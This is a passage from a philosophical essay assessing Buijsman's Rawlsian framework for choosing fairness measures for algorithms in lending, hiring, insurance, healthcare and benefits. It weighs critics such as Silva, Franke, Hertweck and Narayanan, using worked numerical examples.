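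Buijsman is less sure which rule applies to healthcare. Ill health limits the positions a person can reach, so diagnosis might belong under fair equality of opportunity. The choice matters because plain demographic parity would require equal rates of diagnosis even if one group had twice as much lung cancer as another, so the system would have to miss real cancers or report false ones. Buijsman leaves it partly to organisations to judge whether a decision is fundamental to people's access to society. Two hospitals could therefore follow his method carefully and choose different measures, which is hard to reconcile with his demand that a theory should guide action.

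### Hiring and education

Fair equality of opportunity requires that a person's social background not affect their competitive prospects. Buijsman thinks the most natural test is a causal one, which checks whether an applicant's background influenced the decision. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva, proposes one such test. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, allowing for everything in their life that would have changed as a result. To apply this to an applicant from a poor family, the employer would have to estimate what grades the same person would have earned in a rich family.

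This requires a causal model of how background shapes grades, work experience and everything else the system uses. Buijsman says that many real situations have no accurate causal model, and that errors in such models are hard to spot. The 2017 paper warned that even experiments on every variable cannot generally confirm the assumptions behind these models, because nobody observes the same person growing up in two families.

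Buijsman falls back on demographic parity, or its conditional form. One argument for it is that talent is spread equally across groups, so truly equal opportunities should lead to equal participation. He thinks enforcing parity may be the best way to make unequal opportunities more equal.

His other argument relies on *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022). They claim that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair with a trivial modification. If they are right, an employer could get the benefits of counterfactual fairness without a causal model.

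After Buijsman's paper came out, Silva (2024) showed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that this equivalence does not hold in general. An employer that accepts the top 10% of applicants from poor families and the top 10% from rich families satisfies demographic parity. But its choices are counterfactually fair only if the people at the top of the poor group would also have been at the top of the rich group, had they grown up rich. Some of them may instead have done well because hardship pushed them. In Silva's example with normally distributed scores, the answer depends on the correlation between a person's actual score and the score they would have had in the other group. No data can reveal that correlation. Parity gives counterfactual fairness in this example only if we assume that everyone would keep the same rank.

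The claim in the other direction, that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, holds in a special case. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for a model of university admissions without confounding, meaning that no hidden factor influences both group membership and the other variables. This is a strong assumption for family background, since parents' education, for instance, may affect both a family's wealth and a child's grades.

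The Berkeley case gives a reason to prefer conditional parity. Women can have a lower admission rate than men overall but an equal or higher rate in every department, if a larger share of them apply to departments that reject most applicants. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the total disappears or reverses within the parts. Comparing applicants to the same department avoids it. But the claimed equivalence concerned plain parity, so it would not support conditional parity even if it were true. Conditioning on exam results can also hide the inequality that Rawls cares about, if poor applicants got worse results because they went to worse schools.

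How much an employer may condition on ability depends on whether talent counts as luck, and Buijsman is inconsistent about this. When he introduces equality of opportunity, he lists natural talent with race and gender among the "lucky" attributes that should not determine who gets a position. When he discusses hiring, he says that natural talents may lead to differences. The second statement is closer to Rawls's principle, which compares people of equal talent and motivation. It also fits better with conditional parity, since an employer who had to treat talent as irrelevant luck could hardly compare applicants of similar ability.

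An employer who hired by lottery would pass both parity and the causal test, because neither requires choosing people who can do the job. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use this example to argue that distributive fairness needs to be combined with procedural fairness, which they suggest measuring by how accurately the system selects people who go on to perform well. In the same chapter, they recommend causal measures for hiring but don't repeat the 2023 warning about missing causal models.

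Rawls ranks fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle, but the welfare check may reverse that order. It would do so if an employer could drop parity because it lowers a disadvantaged group's welfare. Some of what Buijsman says supports this reading, such as his suggestion that effects on welfare could guide tough choices. Elsewhere he treats welfare as evidence of opportunity. If parity leaves the intended beneficiaries further behind, it has probably failed to give them real opportunities. This use of welfare fits Rawls's ranking, because the employer is testing whether parity achieves equality of opportunity, not trading that equality for something else.

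Silva adds that the harm from a failed degree or business, which matters to both rules, depends partly on who pays for it. Governments or charities could help cover the losses of disadvantaged borrowers, and universities could make it easier for struggling students to transfer. In the loan example, a scheme that cut the harm of a default from −4 to −1 would turn the option with 150 defaulters from a loss of 150 into a gain of 300. The option with 40 defaulters would still be the best, at +340.

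### Benefits and missing data

This scheme is harder to apply to social benefits, because people in need have a right to them. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare allowance affair, in which widespread discrimination, partly by an AI system, led to the fall of the government. The system disproportionately and unjustifiably classified people from one group as fraudsters, and each false positive meant that an innocent person was accused of fraud.

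The rules do not cover which measure a benefits agency should use, and the welfare rule alone may give the wrong answer. If money recovered from real fraudsters paid for higher benefits, a system could wrongly accuse some families and still leave the poor better off on average. Someone entitled to support could reasonably object that this average gain does not justify cutting off theirs. The agency would need a limit on wrongful accusations that applies regardless of the average gain.

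Even where the welfare rule clearly applies, an organisation will often lack the information to follow it. It may not know how well off the worst-off are now, let alone how a new system will affect them in the long run. No single measure of welfare works for loans, health and everything else, and any choice of measure involves value judgements.

Buijsman accepts all this and expects mistakes. But he argues that under the difference principle people at least know what to estimate, so they can defend a decision based on their best estimate. For a practical measure, he suggests starting with the good that the system distributes, such as loans or health. He also wants more simulations of absolute effects, which developers could use as benchmarks for new fairness methods.

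This is a sensible way to start, but a credit score can be a misleading stand-in for welfare. A family could lose points and still be better off for having bought a house, or keep its score and suffer from being refused a loan. The simulation of lending counts a refusal as zero, though Liu and colleagues explain how to add a penalty for it. Adding one makes generous lending the better policy in more cases.

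## Where critics and rival views part from Buijsman

The only criticism here that names Buijsman's 2023 paper comes from a chapter he co-wrote with Veluwenkamp. They say that anyone who picks a theory of justice has to defend the choice, and that Buijsman "offers no such defense", relying instead on Rawls's influence. The other critics mostly target Rawlsian approaches to algorithms in general, or fairness measures of any kind, so it isn't immediately clear whether their arguments affect his rules.

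### Why Rawls?

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp borrow a method from conceptual engineering, a branch of philosophy that tries to improve concepts as well as analyse them. Astronomers revised a concept in this way when they redefined "planet". The method distinguishes a concept, such as justice, from more specific readings of it, called conceptions. Getting from a concept to a metric takes two steps.

For Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, the first step is to ask what the concept ought to do, since its actual role may be bad. "Justice" in some societies, for example, may serve mainly to punish a minority harshly. They suggest that fairness should guide how people treat one another and so promote social harmony and trust. The designer then picks the conception that does this best in the given context.

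In the second step, the designer breaks the conception into measurable parts, gives reasons for including each one, decides its weight, and combines the parts into a metric.

Their other example, besides Buijsman's work, is a 2023 paper on insurance by Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi. Insurance spreads costs, so it involves a kind of solidarity, which the paper divides into two forms. Under risk solidarity, everyone shares all the risks, as when a health insurer charges sick and healthy people the same premium. Under chance solidarity, people with similar risks share only the cost of bad luck. Baumann and Loi think most insurance, including car insurance, is based on chance solidarity.

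Suppose careful drivers cost an insurer €400 a year on average and risky drivers €800. Group A has 800 careful and 200 risky drivers, and Group B has 500 of each. Under chance solidarity, careful drivers pay €400 and risky drivers €800, whatever their group. This satisfies predictive parity, because people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims in both groups, but it violates demographic parity, because the average premium is €480 in Group A and €600 in Group B. If the insurer charged both groups €540 on average, Group A would pay for part of Group B's risk.

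If Group B is poorer, though, that subsidy may be the better choice under Buijsman's welfare rule, since it saves the group's members an average of €60 a year. The subsidy would fail if a rival insurer attracted Group A's drivers with lower premiums, so a follower of Rawls might prefer the state to pay for it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that the least advantaged may well be better off with a larger subsidy than chance solidarity allows, so the two conceptions lead to different premiums.

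Buijsman had criticised Loi and Christen for making organisations weigh abstract moral principles against each other. The new procedure is less abstract, because an insurer can discuss what car insurance is for without estimating the probability that utilitarianism is true. But "social harmony and trust" is a vague standard, since careful drivers may resent paying for others and poor drivers may resent high premiums. The case for chance solidarity also seems to rest on how car insurance works now, although Buijsman and Veluwenkamp warn that a concept's actual role may not be the right one. The second step also requires weights, and Buijsman had criticised Loi and Christen for that too.

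Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect these discussions to remain difficult, and in the meantime they advise organisations to be open about which conception they use and why. This is good advice, but such a disclosure, like a model card, informs a discussion and does not settle it.

They do briefly connect Rawls to social harmony. Rawls argued that people would agree to his principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. Johan Gustafsson disputed this, arguing that people behind the veil would not choose the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, reply that his models of the choice beg the question in favour of utilitarianism.

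Even if the reply succeeds, people who know their own positions may still reject the principle. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) points out that redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States. He expects fierce resistance to any fairness criterion the public dislikes, however good the philosophical case for it. If fairness is supposed to produce harmony and trust, evidence about which rules borrowers and drivers accept should count for or against Rawls, but Buijsman and Veluwenkamp do not offer any.

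### Can a rule for society govern one system?

Rawls wrote his principles for what he called the basic structure of society. The Prindle Institute (2026) lists the parts of that structure as the constitution, the courts, legal forms of property, the economy and the family, and does not include a bank's credit model.

Buijsman replies that companies are part of society and that their actions seriously affect its structure. A society cannot live up to Rawls's principles if only its government follows them. He does not expect a company to fix unequal access to education, but he thinks concern for the worst-off should guide anyone who distributes benefits and harms.

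One objection starts from Rawls's own argument. He thought people behind the veil would use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But he also wrote that maximin is not a good guide to uncertain choices in general. It suits the choice of society's basic principles because people behind the veil cannot estimate the probabilities or change their minds later, have little to gain above a secure minimum, and might otherwise end up with something terrible. A bank can usually replace its credit model, and it knows a lot about probabilities. A false positive rate is itself a probability, so people who had to ignore probabilities could not compare fairness measures.

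This is a good objection to putting a bank's software designers behind a veil of ignorance, but Buijsman instead asks what a bank should do to help satisfy the principle that Rawls derived for society.

Buijsman still has to say who the worst-off are. Suppose an insurer wrongly rejects a valid claim for €1,000 from someone who paid a €50 premium. That customer has lost €1,050 and would have been better off without insurance. If the worst-off are the people whom the system treats worst, the difference principle would rule out insurance. Buijsman avoids this by defining the worst-off in terms of their position in society before the system makes any decisions. This is close to Rawls's own view. According to *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), Rawls gave priority to the total or average benefit of a least advantaged group that includes more than the very worst-off individuals.

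A harder problem is whether many organisations that each follow the rule will together produce a society that satisfies it. In 2024, Ulrik Franke argued that the difference principle lacks this "aggregation property". A simple example has a fund making awards to two students, Ana and Ben, in two rounds:

| | Equal option | Unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 3, Ben 7 |
| Round 2 | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 7, Ben 3 |

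If the fund accepts inequality only when it raises the lowest award, it chooses the equal option twice, and each student ends up with 6. With the unequal options, each would have had 10.

This example depends on a strict reading of the principle, under which an inequality that neither helps nor harms the worst-off is unjust. Rawls offers some support for this reading. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes him as saying that the principle contains an "implicit reference to equal division as a benchmark". But Buijsman requires only the highest absolute welfare for the worst-off. Both options in each round give the lowest student 3, so his rule allows either.

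The example works without the strict reading if the unequal awards are changed to 2 and 10. The equal option then gives the lowest student more in each round, but the fund's choices leave each student with a total of 6 instead of 12.

The problem arises because a different student is worst-off in each round. Buijsman's worst-off are people of low socio-economic status, who are mostly the same people whether they are dealing with a bank or a hospital. If the effects of separate decisions on them simply add up, the best choice for them in each case is also the best for them overall. So the objection applies to his version of the rule in two situations, but does not refute it in general.

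The first is when effects interact. Suppose two lenders each offer a loan that would be worth 10 to a borrower on its own, but taking both would make the borrower default and lose 20 in total. Each lender considers only its own loan and approves it, so the borrower ends up worse off. Interactions like this are probably common in lending, since a default at one bank can lower the credit score that other lenders use.

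The second is when the worst-off group changes. Suppose Group B has a welfare of 100 and Group C has 101, and each of two banks can add either 8 to Group B or 6 to Group C. Both banks help Group B because it is worst-off, which leaves B with 116 and C with 101. If they had helped one group each, the totals would have been 108 and 107, so the worst-off group would have had 107 instead of 101.

Finding out how often such things happen would require following the same households across lenders, employers and insurers. A regulator may be able to do this, but a single bank usually can't, which is a reason to apply the principle to the rules that banks follow. Freeman, a philosopher who writes on Rawls, argues that the principles should apply to private law, including property and contract. Lawmakers could then consider the whole credit market when they write the rules for loans.

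*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a published response to Franke, uses examples and simulations to argue that local fairness is not enough, and suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income may do more. That may well be true, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp agree that Rawls's principle also calls for social welfare programmes. But a bank still has to decide which model to use under current taxes and benefits.

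### Absolute welfare or comparisons between groups?

Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, share much of Buijsman's view, although he faults their measure for comparing groups. Like him, they complain that a developer can achieve parity by making one group worse off without helping the other. They propose reducing the maximum error by giving extra weight during training to the cases where the model makes its largest errors. This does not require data on race or gender, because they expect people who suffer systematic errors to come mostly from disadvantaged groups.

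However, their definition of a fair model only compares the errors of different subgroups, so it does not match this procedure. A model with a 10% error rate in both groups meets the definition, while one with error rates of 5% and 8% does not, even though it is more accurate for both groups. Buijsman's criticism is right about the definition, but a developer who followed the procedure would choose the second model because its maximum error rate is lower.

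Barsotti and Koçer also say that minimising the maximum error is equivalent to maximising the minimum utility. This is true only if all errors are equally harmful. If a repaid loan is worth +1 and a default −4, as before, a bank that refuses ten good borrowers lowers their group's utility by 10, while a bank that approves eight defaulters lowers it by 32, despite making fewer errors.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) offer a better defence of group comparisons in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*. They argue that most theories of justice describe what each individual should get, and that real systems always fall short of this. Group measures instead test whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. A bank that tosses a coin for every loan treats groups equally but distributes loans badly, while a teacher who marks down only the few students from a minority gives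 almost everyone the right grade but is unfair to that minority. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that a system needs to pass both the individual and the group test.

They illustrate this with two distributions of hourly wages. Groups A and B have similar talent and motivation, and B is the marginalised group:

| | €10 | €20 | €30 | €40 | €50 | €60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First distribution | A | B | A | B | A | B |
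| Second distribution | B | B | B | A | A | A |

The worst-off person gets €10 in both, so the two are equally good under maximin for individuals. Hertweck and colleagues think that someone who cares about the worst-off should still prefer the first.

Buijsman can agree without comparing the groups, because he looks at a disadvantaged group's absolute welfare. Group B averages €40 in the first distribution and €20 in the second.

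Another argument from Hertweck and colleagues is a bigger problem for Buijsman, though they direct it at other researchers who maximise the average of the worst-off group. Suppose 95 members of one group have a welfare of 100 and five have 0, while everyone in a second group has 60. The second group has the lower average, so a rule that maximises the lowest group average would favour it and ignore the five people with nothing. Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of each group instead. The problem is serious when Buijsman uses black mortgage applicants as a stand-in for the worst-off, since some of them are well-off, but less so when he uses people of low socio-economic status.

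Suppose two lending systems leave poor borrowers equally well off in total and make the same number of bad loans to them. One spreads the bad loans across ethnic groups, and the other makes nearly all of them to poor black borrowers. If the poor as a whole are the worst-off group, the systems are equally good under Buijsman's welfare rule, which seems wrong. He could choose a narrower group, such as poor black borrowers, and he says that the choice of group is important. But an auditor may discover that this group needs attention only by comparing groups, so comparisons are useful for finding problems even if absolute welfare decides which system is better.

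### Are fairness measures the right thing to study?

Some critics would rather change the conditions that make fairness measures conflict than choose among the measures. The measures conflict because base rates differ between groups, and the conflict matters because people whom a system judges unfavourably lose something important. Reformers can both reduce the inequalities that make one group less likely to repay a loan or more likely to reoffend, and reduce the harm that follows from a bad score. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin takes the second approach to equal opportunity. He wants society to depend less on a few high-stakes contests, so that missing out on college, for example, would hurt a person's prospects less.

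Pretrial detention shows why this might be better than adjusting the algorithm. A court that predicted reoffending perfectly would have no false positives or false negatives, so it would satisfy both separation and predictive parity. But if discrimination had left more black defendants in conditions that lead to crime, the court would still detain a larger share of them. A court that detained fewer people before trial would do less harm whichever fairness measure it used.

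None of these points refutes the theorem, and a lender still needs to know what to do while base rates differ. Buijsman could accept most of these points, since he says the best solution may be to improve the situation in ways other than enforcing a fairness measure. The disagreement is mainly about where researchers should spend their effort.

Narayanan, a co-author of the textbook chapter *Classification*, goes further. He thinks an algorithm's statistical properties are only weakly connected to what happens to people, so treating fairness as a property of the algorithm is "effectively a category error". If fairness is a property of the whole decision-making system, researchers have to study the organisation, the people it makes decisions about and the society around them.

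His best example is automated hiring. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave a candidate much higher scores after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool like this could pass a bias audit and still be useless for predicting job performance. Employers tend to use such tools for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, so poorer applicants bear most of the burden. An audit that compares groups within one system would miss both problems. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp could detect that the tool is useless, because they also want to measure how well selected candidates perform, but they would need to look beyond one employer to see who bears the burden.

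Narayanan also doubts that people can settle their values before they choose a policy. He cites Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators discover how much they value things like freedom and security by choosing between specific policies. This challenges the two-step procedure, which starts with the purpose of fairness and ends with a metric. Buijsman's method is less rigid, since he works through individual cases and asks what each kind of mistake does to people. Still, he expects a theory to settle the trade-off, whereas Narayanan would leave many such questions to democratic politics. Amazon, for example, offered free same-day delivery in areas chosen for cost and efficiency, and white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in them. Narayanan doesn't think scholars should decide how much of that gap Amazon has a duty to close.

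Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's practical reason for keeping fairness measures is that developers already know how to train models with them. Their more principled reason is that tracking the distribution of an algorithm's decisions separately lets an auditor distinguish its effects on people's financial position from those of other causes. If a bank's poor customers are falling into debt, the auditor needs to know whether the model approves too many bad loans or the bank charges excessive fees.

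Narayanan could accept the principled reason, since he allows that fairness measures may be useful as diagnostics. The practical reason would not persuade him, because he thinks developers should never require a system to satisfy a measure. Buijsman's case for enforcing equal false positive rates is weak for a similar reason, since equalizing them does not guarantee the best outcome for poor borrowers. A trial could compare a lender that enforces the measure with one that spends the same money on lower fees or help for borrowers in difficulty, and check whose customers are better off a few years later.
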